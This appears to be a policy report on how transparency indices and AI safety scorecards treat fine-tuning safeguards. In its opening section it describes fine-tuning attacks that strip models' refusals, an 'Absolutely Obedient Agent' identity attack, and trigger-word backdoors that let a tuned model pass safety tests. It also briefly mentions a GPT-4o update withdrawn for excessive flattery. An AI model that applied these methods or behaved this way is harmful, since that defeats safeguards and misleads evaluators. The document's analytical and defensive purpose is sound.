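# How AI Transparency Indices and Lab Scorecards Rate Fine-Tuning Safeguards, and Whether They Should Cover Fine-Tuning Hosts

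## Fine-tuning, its safeguards and the companies that offer it

Several groups publish ratings of the companies that build large AI models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts give companies letter grades for how safely they behave. On his website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman evaluates what the leading companies do to avert catastrophes. Each rating is based on a list of indicators, which are the individual questions or criteria used to judge a company. A few of these indicators concern fine-tuning.

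Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft letters in the firm's style. Each example is usually a prompt paired with the answer the customer wants, and not many are needed. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at ten and suggests starting with fifty.

The training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change Δθ to the original weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

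Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's prompt in example i, sᵢ is the standing instruction that precedes it, aᵢ is the desired answer, and p is the probability that the altered model gives to that answer. The sum depends only on how likely the model is to produce the customer's answers, and it shrinks as that likelihood rises. A model refuses to explain how to build a bomb because its developer, the company that trained it, taught it to refuse earlier, using other examples. The refusals persist only to the extent that the new training happens not to change them.

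### The 2023 experiment

Qi and colleagues tested how easily fine-tuning undoes a model's training to refuse harmful requests. They used Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights they could download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's paid service. For the first attack, they paired 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with answers that complied and trained the models on each set for five passes. They then tested each model on 330 other harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

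"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised its rate of harmful responses to test prompts from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, which took five updates of the weights, and to about 80% with fifty. The paper concludes that the safety training of the time made relatively shallow changes to a model. This is hard to dispute when five updates undo much of the effect of thousands of training examples or more.

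Fine-tuning can raise a model's harmfulness rate even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In a second attack, the team wrote ten innocuous dialogues in which the model adopts a new identity, an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and carries out harmless requests. After ten passes over them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. The last test was not an attack. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The starting rates differ between tests because the standing instructions were different. Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for this unintended increase and do not choose between them. The model may forget older training as it learns new material, or training that rewards helpfulness may weaken its tendency to refuse.

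These figures measure how readily the models complied with harmful requests. GPT-4 scored whether a reply broke the usage policy, not whether its instructions would work, and a 2023 model contained less knowledge that could be dangerous than a current one does. Later work has confirmed that fine-tuning weakens safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

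### Where a provider can act

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training data and the provider runs the training on its own machines. The customer then sends prompts to the tuned model, often without receiving its weights. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defences for such services, therefore assumes that the provider fully controls the training and that an attacker can only submit a harmful dataset. A fine-tuning safeguard is any measure meant to stop fine-tuning from removing a model's protections. A provider that controls the training has about six places to put one.

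A provider that sells through accounts can check who is behind an account before it trains anything, as banks do. Some terms of service require only a declaration. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), which govern that AI company's training service, customers confirm that they are on no sanctions list. Even a thorough identity check would not help with the Alpaca result, where an honest customer causes the damage by accident.

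Providers can also screen the training file a customer uploads. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check, used for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, that looks for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content before training starts. If it finds any above a set severity, the job fails and the customer is not charged. How much such a check catches depends on the tool. Qi and colleagues ran the 100 harmful requests from their largest attack through three moderation tools, which flagged 17%, 4% and 6% of them, while GPT-4 flagged all 100. None of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged the obedient-agent dialogues. Screening also requires the provider to inspect its customers' data, and some customers will have good reasons to object.

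A provider can also constrain the training run. One family of methods limits how far the model may move from the original, and *Surgery* (2026) is a recent proposal for intervening during training. Qi and colleagues used a cruder method, mixing examples of refusals into the customer's file. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten refusals reduced the rate for the obedient-agent attack from 87.3% to 13.0%. These are large reductions for a simple measure, but the model remained much less safe than it was before fine-tuning.

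A provider can test a fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. OpenAI, which is winding down its fine-tuning service, tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including self-harm, threats and advice on committing illicit acts. If too many answers fail in any one category, the company blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. But a customer can train a model to hide harmful behavior from such tests. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 refusals and 100 harmful examples, adding three trigger words to each harmful request. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain test requests, so it looked nearly as safe as the original, but the rate was 63.3% when the requests included the trigger words.

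If the provider also runs the tuned model for the customer, it can filter the model's inputs and outputs. The filters are separate programs, so they keep working even if the model stops refusing harmful requests. This makes them a useful backstop for what the earlier checks miss.

Finally, a provider can monitor how customers use the service and close accounts. Together AI, which fine-tunes and runs other companies' models, reserves the right in its May 2026 terms to monitor use for compliance, and to suspend or end access if a customer breaches the agreement or if it needs to prevent a credible risk of harm. Thinking Machines Lab reserves a similar right to monitor, "but not the obligation". Such clauses allow a company to act but are not evidence that it does. A customer's settings may also limit what the company can review. For example, Together AI's customers can choose an option under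 which the company keeps their data and outputs no longer than each request requires.

### After a download

All six measures depend on the provider's control of the machines. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. None of the six measures applies when someone tunes such a model on their own hardware.

There is also a case in between, which is important for the companies in this report. Thinking Machines Lab may let customers tune certain open models on its service and then download the resulting weights. Before the download, the company can still check the customer, screen the training file, constrain the training, test the result and refuse to hand over a model that fails. After the download, output filters and account closures are no longer effective, because the customer can run the model without the filter and keep a copy after losing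 the account. The customer can also train the model again, which could undo whatever the training constraints preserved.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model's files once others have downloaded them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs itself, and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that licence terms are a weak substitute for recall, because developers often cannot enforce them.

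The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights beforehand. Some researchers are working on tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive later fine-tuning by whoever holds the weights. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model has less to reveal once its refusals are gone. Casper and colleagues expect that work on tampering will make harmful fine-tuning more laborious but not impossible.

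### The companies

What a company can do about fine-tuning follows from what it controls, and on that basis there are four kinds to keep apart.

A closed-model vendor keeps its weights private and sells access to the model, sometimes including hosted fine-tuning. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, ran the fine-tuning and served the fine-tuned models, so all six measures were available to it.

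DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its model weights. It can shape a model before release and attach conditions to it, but it has no control over other people's training runs on their own copies.

Together AI is a fine-tuning host, a company that offers hosted fine-tuning of open-weight models that others developed. It advertises fine-tuning for models including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so a customer can fine-tune an OpenAI model without dealing with OpenAI. Together AI did none of the original safety training, and it leaves it to customers to comply with each model's terms. But the data and the training run pass through its machines, so it is in nearly the same position to intervene as a closed-model vendor.

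The large cloud companies fall into several of these categories at once. Google trains the Gemini models and keeps their weights private, releases the weights of its Gemma models, and rents out computing power through Google Cloud. Microsoft combines the categories differently, by offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI developed.

Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, divides the industry differently. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* has a category of "model adapters" that includes both those who fine-tune an open model and the service providers who support them, such as the data company Databricks. It recommends that adapters apply content filters suited to the use and keep evaluating the adapted model. That category is too broad for determining who could have stopped a harmful training run, because the customer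 who picks the data and the host that runs the job have different duties and very different opportunities to stop it.

### Disclosure and conduct

A company's rating also depends on what the raters reward, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index rewards disclosure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives 13 companies scores out of 100 and specifies what a company would have to disclose to satisfy each indicator. In an example from the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a developer earns the point for wages if it discloses that it pays its data workers one cent an hour, but not if it pays them $20 an hour and keeps the figure private.

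The same logic would apply if such an index had an indicator on fine-tuning safeguards. A company that published a page stating that it screens no data, tests no tuned models and filters no outputs would earn the point, because it would have fully disclosed that it has no safeguards. A competitor that did all three but told nobody would earn nothing. This is defensible because customers, journalists and regulators can act on an honest admission, but the score would not measure safety. The 2023 edition warns that greater transparency does not guarantee more responsible development.

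The AI Safety Index grades companies on their conduct. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and gave grades from A to F against absolute standards. One indicator, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", covers whether providers have protections that prevent fine-tuning from disabling safety mechanisms, so having none would count against a company even if it openly admitted this.

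In practice the two approaches are more similar than this suggests. The experts rely mostly on what companies publish, and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify company claims and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. A company that has good safeguards but says nothing about them can therefore score badly under either approach.

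## What the Foundation Model Transparency Index asks about fine-tuning

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has no indicator on fine-tuning by customers. The 2025 edition does cover the filters that companies offer to businesses building on their models, the enforcement of usage rules, and the release of weights. But a company can earn every point in those areas without disclosing how it screens a customer's training file or whether it tests the resulting model.

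### How the index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use after release. For each indicator, Wan and colleagues wrote a short question, notes on what would satisfy it, and a sample answer that would earn the point.

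The index scores each company on a single flagship model. Participating companies chose theirs as of May 2025 in consultation with the index team, based on the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. OpenAI's was o3, Google's was Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek's was DeepSeek-R1. But the models that customers fine-tune are not always the flagships. Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Microsoft offers fine-tuning of GPT-4o. Because the index scores OpenAI on o3, it would miss both models even if it had a question about fine-tuning.

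Seven of the 13 companies answered the questions themselves, in reports that could include information they had never published. The index team wrote the other six reports from public documents. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes all 13 reports (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

For those six companies, the team also ran an AI agent that searched the same kinds of sources. The agent was most useful on the 36 downstream indicators, which concern a model's use. For each company, it found material that the human searchers had missed on between 3 and 14 of these indicators. Companies tend to describe their fine-tuning safeguards in developer guides, as OpenAI does with its tests of tuned models, so if the index included a question about these safeguards, its team could probably find many of the answers.

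Two team members then scored each company on each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to make a first reply. The exchanges that followed raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, a large increase given the average final score of 41. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the effort a company puts into the process considerably affects its score.

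The index's first edition, in October 2023, scored 10 companies, and the second, in May 2024, scored 14 on the same indicators. The third came out on December 9, 2025, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) announced it in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). For that edition the team kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and reworked the rest, so the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 partly reflects a harder test and a different set of companies. The 2025 paper mentions a 2026 edition, but as of early December 2026 no announcement of one has surfaced.

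The 2025 paper also gives two different totals for Anthropic, 43 and 46, and two for Meta, 28 and 31. The higher totals fit the other evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI scored differently on 15 indicators, and Anthropic did better on 13 of them, which puts it 11 points above OpenAI's 35, at 46. According to the results page of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Meta fell 29 points from its 2024 score of 60, which gives 31.

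Percy Liang, one of the index's authors, co-founded the fine-tuning host Together AI, and the paper discloses this. The index does not rate Together AI, and nothing in the paper suggests that the connection influenced the choice of indicators.

### The missing questions

None of the first 98 indicators in the 2025 specification concerns fine-tuning by customers, and the remaining two, on whistleblower protection and commitments to governments, are unlikely to. The specification mentions fine-tuning only as part of the developer's own work. In one sample answer, a company lists fine-tuning among the stages of building its model. In another, a company discloses that its model is a fine-tuned version of someone else's.

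The 2023 and 2024 editions seem to have had the same gap. In Wan and colleagues' outline, the 35 downstream indicators from those years covered distribution, usage rules, model behavior, data protection, documentation and effects on society. The notes to some indicators may mention fine-tuning in passing, but it was not a topic of its own. The 2025 edition is, if anything, closer to the subject. It added a group called Downstream Mitigations, which has five indicators, three of them new.

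The omission is more striking because the index does cover the screening of training data. Three indicators cover the methods a developer uses to process its training data, the purpose of those methods, and how the developer carries them out. OpenAI answered that it filters its training data with safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a tool that flags harmful text. It earned none of the three points because the scorers found no substantive account of all the processing involved. The index applies this demanding standard to the developer's own data but has no standard for the data that customers upload to a fine-tuning service.

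The table gives the nearest indicator in the 2025 edition for each of the six measures available to a company that runs its customers' fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning safeguard | Nearest 2025 indicator | What earns the point | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking who the customer is | Permitted and prohibited users | Describing who may use the model, or stating that there are no restrictions | Point |
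| Screening the training file | None | | |
| Constraining the training run | None | | |
| Testing the tuned model | None | | |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | External developer mitigations | Disclosing filters or guidance, or stating that the company offers neither | Point |
| Monitoring use and closing accounts | Acceptable-use enforcement, process and frequency (two indicators) | Describing the process and giving figures, or stating that the company does not enforce its policy | No points |

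The index has no indicator for the three measures that exist only because there is a training run. The other three apply to any AI service, and the index covers them in that general form. For example, its question about permitted users concerns published rules. OpenAI earned the point for its minimum age and its ban on customers under sanctions, and did not have to show that it checks anyone's identity.

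### OpenAI's points

The indicator closest to a fine-tuning safeguard is "External developer mitigations", which covers whether a company provides "built-in or recommended mitigations against adversarial attacks" to businesses that build on its model. A company earns the point by disclosing technical protections, publishing recommended practices, or stating that it does neither. The notes name three kinds of adversarial attack: prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model reads; jailbreaking, which gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse; and malicious queries. All three reach a finished model through its prompts, whereas a harmful training file changes the model itself before anyone sends it a prompt.

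In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI says that its Moderation API gives customers the same classifiers the company uses internally to check prompts and outputs automatically, and that it publishes guides to safe practice. The scorers awarded the point with only the justification "Moderation API suffices".

This is correct under the rule. But the Moderation API is optional, and a customer who has fine-tuned a model to help with fraud will not use it. OpenAI's tests of tuned models, which can block a model from deployment, are far more relevant to that customer. OpenAI did not mention them in its answer and had no reason to, since one protection was enough. Its score would have been the same if it had dropped the tests or made them stricter.

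The same is true of the rest of the Downstream Mitigations group, in which OpenAI earned all five points, a seventh of its total of 35. For "Documentation for responsible use", the scorers accepted OpenAI's guide to safety practices. For "Internal product and service mitigations", they accepted its description of the filters and monitoring in its own products. OpenAI earned the point for detecting machine-generated content because images made with DALL·E 3, a tool that o3 can use, carry a record of their origin. The index lists o3 itself as producing only text.

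"Enterprise mitigations" is the oddest of the five when applied to fine-tuning. The question covers additional or specialized protections for large customers, and the notes give private deployments, custom filters and detailed logs as examples. OpenAI earned the point with a list of privacy and security features. It does not train on business customers' data by default, it encrypts conversations, and it lets some customers arrange for it to keep none of their data. These features protect the customer, but they do not protect other people from what the customer does with a tuned model, and keeping no data could make misuse harder to spot. The single point therefore covers both kinds of protection, even though they can conflict.

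The indicators on enforcement are stricter. An acceptable use policy (AUP) sets out what customers may do with a model. To earn the point for "AUP enforcement process", a company has to describe how it detects, reviews and responds to violations. A single line reserving the right to close accounts doesn't qualify under the indicator's notes. Clauses reserving a right to monitor, like those in the terms of Together AI and Thinking Machines Lab, would probably not qualify either.

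For the 2024 edition, OpenAI described a system of automated classifiers and human reviewers, with warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders, and investigations of unusual traffic. For 2025 it disclosed only that the model can refuse to call the image generator when a prompt may break the rules. The scorers found no substantive response here either, and they gave OpenAI no point for enforcement statistics because it supplied none. Since the index measures disclosure, this shows that OpenAI disclosed less about o3 than it had about GPT-4, not that it stopped policing its customers. Anthropic was the only company to earn all five points for its acceptable use policy, including the one for statistics.

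The index also has indicators on safety training, which fine-tuning can undo. Under Model Mitigations, a company earns points for listing the measures it took in the later stages of training, matching each measure to a risk, and publishing test results from before and after. The sample answer for the test results uses HarmBench, a standard set of tests for harmful behavior. In that example, attempts to get misinformation out of the model succeed 80% of the time before the safety measures and 2% afterwards.

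OpenAI earned all three points. It listed several kinds of refusal training and compared o3 with versions that lacked them. Anthropic and IBM were the only other companies to earn the point for results. But the index does not require a third measurement after a customer trains the released model further, like the one Qi and colleagues made. A company can therefore let readers assume that the safeguards last through that training.

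### Points for having no safeguards

On all five Downstream Mitigations indicators, a company earns the same credit for stating that it has no safeguard as for describing one. The notes for "Documentation for responsible use" give an example of such a statement, in which the company says it offers its model as is and leaves responsible use to its customers.

DeepSeek scored 0% on this group and 32 overall. Under this rule, if it had published five sentences truthfully stating that it puts no protections in its own products, offers none to other businesses or to large customers, cannot detect its model's output and provides no guidance on responsible use, its score on the group would have risen to 100% and its total to 37, two points above OpenAI's, without making anyone using its models safer. DeepSeek had the opportunity to make these disclosures, since it took part in the exchange over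 its draft scores.

The rule encourages honest admissions and avoids penalizing a company for lacking something its product does not need. For example, OpenAI earned the point for "Regional policy variations" by stating that its usage policies do not vary by region, which was all it had to disclose.

The scores for the whole group show how little it separates the companies.

| Downstream Mitigations score | Companies |
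|---|---|
| 100% | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Writer |
| 80% | Meta, Mistral |
| 40% | Alibaba, Midjourney, xAI |
| 0% | DeepSeek |

The average is 75%, the highest of the 15 groups for which Wan and colleagues report averages. Companies averaged 32% on disclosing risks and 15% on the properties of their training data. Every company at 100% wrote its own report except Anthropic, which engaged extensively with the index team. The index team wrote the reports for all four companies at 40% or below, so some of the difference in scores may come from participation. DeepSeek's 0% means that neither DeepSeek nor the index team produced a sufficient disclosure on any of the five questions, not that DeepSeek has no safeguards.

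### Weights and access

The rule on disclosed absence does not apply to the "Open weights" indicator, which concerns what a company does. A company earns the point if anyone can download its flagship model's weights for free, subject to any restrictions it discloses on who may have them. A company that says it keeps its weights private does not earn the point.

Five of the 13 companies earned this point: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. The result is awkward for fine-tuning safeguards, because DeepSeek gets a point for a release that ended its control over who tunes the model, while OpenAI, which kept control of o3, does not. There is a good reason for the point, since the index is meant to measure transparency and outsiders can learn far more about a model they can examine directly. It is also only one point in a hundred, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta still ranked in the bottom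 half.

Some critics would probably say that a single point for releasing the weights is too little. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023), who work on open models, argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the first edition misunderstood transparency. In his introduction, Nathan Lambert describes transparency as openness in good faith and complains that the index defined it in a way that suits technology companies.

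Google releases the weights of its Gemma models, but it earned no point for open weights because the flagship rule meant it was scored on Gemini 2.5. For the same reason, its score doesn't reflect the fact that anyone can fine-tune Gemma without Google's knowledge.

The index also covers theft of weights, under "Model theft prevention measures". A company earns the point by disclosing specific steps to stop unauthorized copying or release, or by stating that it takes none. Eight companies earned it, including OpenAI, for a blog post on secure infrastructure. Theft matters to fine-tuning because a thief could remove a closed model's refusals as easily as anyone can remove an open model's. But the scores in the Model Mitigations group imply that IBM and AI21 Labs also earned the point, for models whose weights are free to download. The rules allow this, so the same model can earn two points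 that look like opposites.

The "Specialized access" indicator might cover a company that lets only selected partners fine-tune its model. It concerns early access, subsidized access and deeper access, such as access to unpublished weights. To earn the point, a company must report how many users in academia, industry, non-profits and government have such access, to one significant figure. Only Amazon and IBM earned it. OpenAI named several outside organizations that had tested o3 before its release but gave no overall numbers, and it did not earn the point. A company with a restricted fine-tuning program could earn the point by reporting how many partners it has in each sector, regardless of what it lets them train.

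The index covers companies that host other developers' models only through the developers' answers. One indicator asks developers to name a model's top five distribution channels, the services through which people query it or download its weights. Together AI could appear there as a channel for Llama. The next indicator concerns quantization, which means storing weights at lower numerical precision so that a model runs more cheaply. To earn that point, a developer must disclose the precision at which each of its top channels serves the model, including channels that other companies run.

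The index team has therefore already accepted that a developer's disclosure can include what a host does to its model. For several of the 2025 indicators, a developer that lacks the information can still earn the point by saying so and naming the company it depends on for it. The team has not applied either practice to fine-tuning, which can change a model's behavior much more than a reduction in precision usually does.

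## How the AI Safety Index grades protection against fine-tuning

The AI Safety Index has had an indicator on fine-tuning since its first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which included "Fine-tuning protections" among 42 indicators. That edition's reviewers criticized Meta for publishing the weights of its best models because this lets malicious users remove the safeguards. The institute has published a new edition every July and December since, so the next is due in December 2026. The latest, from July 2026, covers fine-tuning more directly than Stanford's index does, but its evidence is thin and the indicator has little effect on a company's grade.

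### How reviewers reach a grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute compile the evidence into six grading sheets, one for each domain. For every indicator, the sheet gives a definition, the reason it matters and the facts about each company. "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning" is an indicator in the Current Harms domain, along with four safety benchmarks and indicators on watermarking, user privacy, major incidents and military use. The July 2026 sheets contain evidence up to June 3, 2026.

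Reviewers read the sheets for the domains they know well and give each company one letter grade per domain, weighing the indicators as they see fit rather than grading each one. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, nobody outside the panel can tell how a company did on fine-tuning safeguards, or whether a reviewer considered them.

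The reviewers have a grading scale for each domain. In Current Harms, an A requires no meaningful safety failures, strong resistance to adversarial attacks and negligible potential for harm, while an F means widespread failures and minimal or ineffective safeguards. The scale has no rule for grading a model that behaves well until someone fine-tunes it, so two reviewers could reasonably give such a model very different grades.

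### The definition and its two cases

The indicator covers protections that stop fine-tuning from disabling a model's safety measures. Its definition distinguishes "supervised or hosted fine-tuning" from a full release of the weights. In the first case, training happens on the company's platform, "where core safety filters remain active". In the second, users can change the model directly and could disable every protection unless the developer has built in tamper-resistant controls.

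Distinguishing the two cases makes sense because a company has far more ways to intervene when it runs the training itself. But the definition assumes that the company uses them. The sheet also justifies the indicator on the grounds that supervised fine-tuning "preserves core safety guardrails", which is the claim the indicator is supposed to test.

Experiments contradict the assumption. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A filter that runs separately from the model may well remain active after such training, but the model itself may stop refusing harmful requests. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a January 2024 policy brief from the same team (Henderson, Qi and colleagues), concluded that hosted fine-tuning can close the gap in risk between closed and open models. It advised policymakers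 to concentrate on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks, and to put less emphasis on whether a model is open or closed. Providers have added safeguards since then, but the brief shows why a rater has to check hosted services one by one.

The word "supervised" may add to the confusion. In machine learning, it means that the model learns from examples with the desired answers attached, not that anyone supervises the customer. Qi and colleagues, for example, used supervised fine-tuning on a copy of Llama-2 that they had downloaded, with no provider monitoring them.

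Under the definition, if a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or weight releases for its frontier systems, meaning its most capable ones, the institute treats these capabilities as "not publicly accessible". This makes sense for weights, which a company can hardly release to the public in secret, but less sense for hosted fine-tuning, which a company might offer to a few large customers under private contracts. For example, the entry for Elon Musk's company xAI does not mention hosted fine-tuning, so a reviewer following the rule would assume that xAI offers none.

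A company that says nothing therefore loses points under Stanford's index, but under the AI Safety Index it gets the benefit of the doubt about whether it has anything to safeguard.

The AI Safety Index has one clear advantage over Stanford's index, which is that its fine-tuning entries cover the smaller and older models that customers actually tune as well as the flagship model.

### The entries in 2025 and 2026

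The table summarizes the entries from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 and July 2026 sheets. "Private" means the company has not released the weights of its frontier model.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private; hosted fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon, with "safety mitigations" | No change |
| OpenAI | Private; hosted fine-tuning of GPT-4o and o4-mini, with "safety mitigations" | Private; smaller gpt-oss models released; hosted fine-tuning of three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini; no statement on mitigations |
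| Google DeepMind | Private; Gemma 3 released; hosted fine-tuning of Gemini 2.0 Flash, with "safety mitigations" | Private; Gemma 4 released; hosted fine-tuning of four Gemini models, with "safety mitigations" |
| Meta | Frontier model Llama 4 Maverick released | Frontier model Muse Spark private; Llama models released earlier |
| xAI | Private; older Grok 1 released | No change |
| DeepSeek | Frontier model released | Frontier model released |
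| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Frontier model released | Frontier model released |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Private; smaller Qwen models released |
| Mistral | Not rated | Frontier model released |

Meta's entry changed the most. In July 2025, its best model, like DeepSeek's, was free to download and had no tamper-resistant safeguards. A year later the entry begins "Frontier model weights protected", because Meta did not release the weights of its new model, Muse Spark. Meta did not add a safeguard against fine-tuning. Anyone with a copy of Llama 4 Maverick can still train it to do whatever they want, and the 2026 sheet still lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for Llama.

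Keeping Muse Spark private reduces one risk, because outsiders cannot retrain a model they do not have. But reviewers cannot learn from this distribution decision how Meta would protect a model that customers could fine-tune.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to invest much more in safety research, "especially tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models". By December 2025 the institute was recommending more caution about releasing weights at all. Meta's move differs from the earlier advice but fits the later advice.

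It is also the easier advice to follow. Neither sheet credits any company with a tamper-resistant safeguard, so for now a company with an open frontier model can improve its entry quickly only by keeping the weights of its next model closed.

In these entries, "protected" means only that the company has not published the weights. It does not mean that the Future of Life Institute has examined the company's defenses against theft. The institute says elsewhere in the 2026 edition that it cannot assess what companies spend on securing their weights because they rarely disclose it.

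OpenAI's 2026 entry adds the open-weight gpt-oss models and includes the company's plan to close its hosted fine-tuning service, which had stopped accepting new users by mid-2026. The entry omits the 2025 statement that "safety mitigations are in place", without explanation. A reviewer might conclude that OpenAI had dropped its safeguards, but the company's documentation describes the tests it runs on tuned models. Neither edition's entry mentions these tests, although they are the most specific evidence available about any of the three hosted services on the sheet.

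The institute is also inconsistent about open releases. In its 2025 sheet, it noted that Google's Gemma models had no tamper-resistant safeguards. In its 2026 sheet, it says the same of open models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, but not of Google's Gemma 4 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. Nothing in the entries suggests that Google or OpenAI had found a safeguard that the others lacked.

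### What lies behind "safety mitigations are in place"

In July 2026, this sentence appears in the entries for Anthropic and Google. It does not identify the mitigations. A provider could justify it with an automatic scan of the training file, a thorough test of every tuned model or a filter on outputs, and these differ a great deal in what they catch. Even a provider that relied only on one of the weak moderation tools Qi and colleagues tried could truthfully claim to have mitigations.

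For Anthropic, the source is a 2024 Amazon Web Services blog post about Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model that customers can fine-tune through Amazon's Bedrock service. The post's title promises better accuracy and quality. The July 2025 entry used another 2024 Amazon post, on best practices for fine-tuning the same model. So the evidence was about two years old when reviewers saw it in June 2026, and it came from a company that sells the service.

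The arrangement also does not quite fit the institute's own definition, which describes hosted fine-tuning as happening on the developer's platform. Amazon runs Bedrock, so the institute has in effect used Amazon's account of its service as evidence about Anthropic. This is a reasonable way to learn about Claude 3 Haiku, but it gives Anthropic the credit or blame for safeguards that Amazon may operate. Amazon is not among the nine companies the index grades.

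The sources cited for Google are more recent. The 2026 entry cites Google's current instructions for tuning Gemini models. In 2025 the institute cited the safety settings for the Gemini API, the interface developers use to access the models. Those settings control filtering while a model is in use, so they matter for a tuned model that Google runs, but they are not evidence that anyone screened the training data or tested the tuned model.

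Some citations for the open-weight models are careless. The entry for DeepSeek's V4 links to the page for R1, an earlier model, and the entry for Z.ai's GLM-5 links to GLM-4.6. The Mistral citation is labeled Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, but leads to a Google search for "mistral large 3". The entries are probably still right, since anyone can see whether a model is available to download. But the errors suggest that nobody checked this part of the sheet closely. Close checking matters more for claims about hosted safeguards, which readers cannot verify as easily.

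The entries for Alibaba Cloud and Mistral mention only their weight releases. But Mistral opened a paid fine-tuning service on its own platform in June 2024, and Alibaba Cloud has let customers fine-tune Qwen models through its Model Studio. If those services were still running in June 2026, the sheet left out the kind of access that the indicator's first case describes. The rule on silence would not justify the omission, because both companies advertised the services publicly.

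The institute could also gather information through its 35-question company survey. Entries elsewhere in the sheets cite survey answers by question number, for example on emergency plans for AI incidents, but no fine-tuning entry does. The survey's sections cover whistleblowing, outside testing before release, internal use of models, and general safety practices and teams. A direct question about screening training files and testing tuned models would fit easily into the last section.

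The institute could also measure protection against fine-tuning. The Current Harms domain already uses results from four sets of benchmarks, but these test the models as their developers supply them. A small fine-tuning job costs very little, so rerunning the same benchmarks after one would be cheap on any service that accepts the institute as a customer. This would give reviewers a measured result to weigh instead of a written description.

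### How much the indicator counts

If a reviewer weighted all nine Current Harms indicators equally, fine-tuning would make up a ninth of a domain that is a sixth of the overall score, or 1/54 of the total. Raising a company's fine-tuning grade from F to A, a gain of four grade points, would therefore add 4/54, or about 0.07, to its overall score. In the July 2026 ranking, a change of that size could reverse the order of only one pair of neighbors, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87).

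This notional weight has changed with the number of other indicators in the domain. It was 1/48 in July 2025, 1/42 in December 2025, and 1/54 in July 2026, when the institute added the indicators on major incidents and military use.

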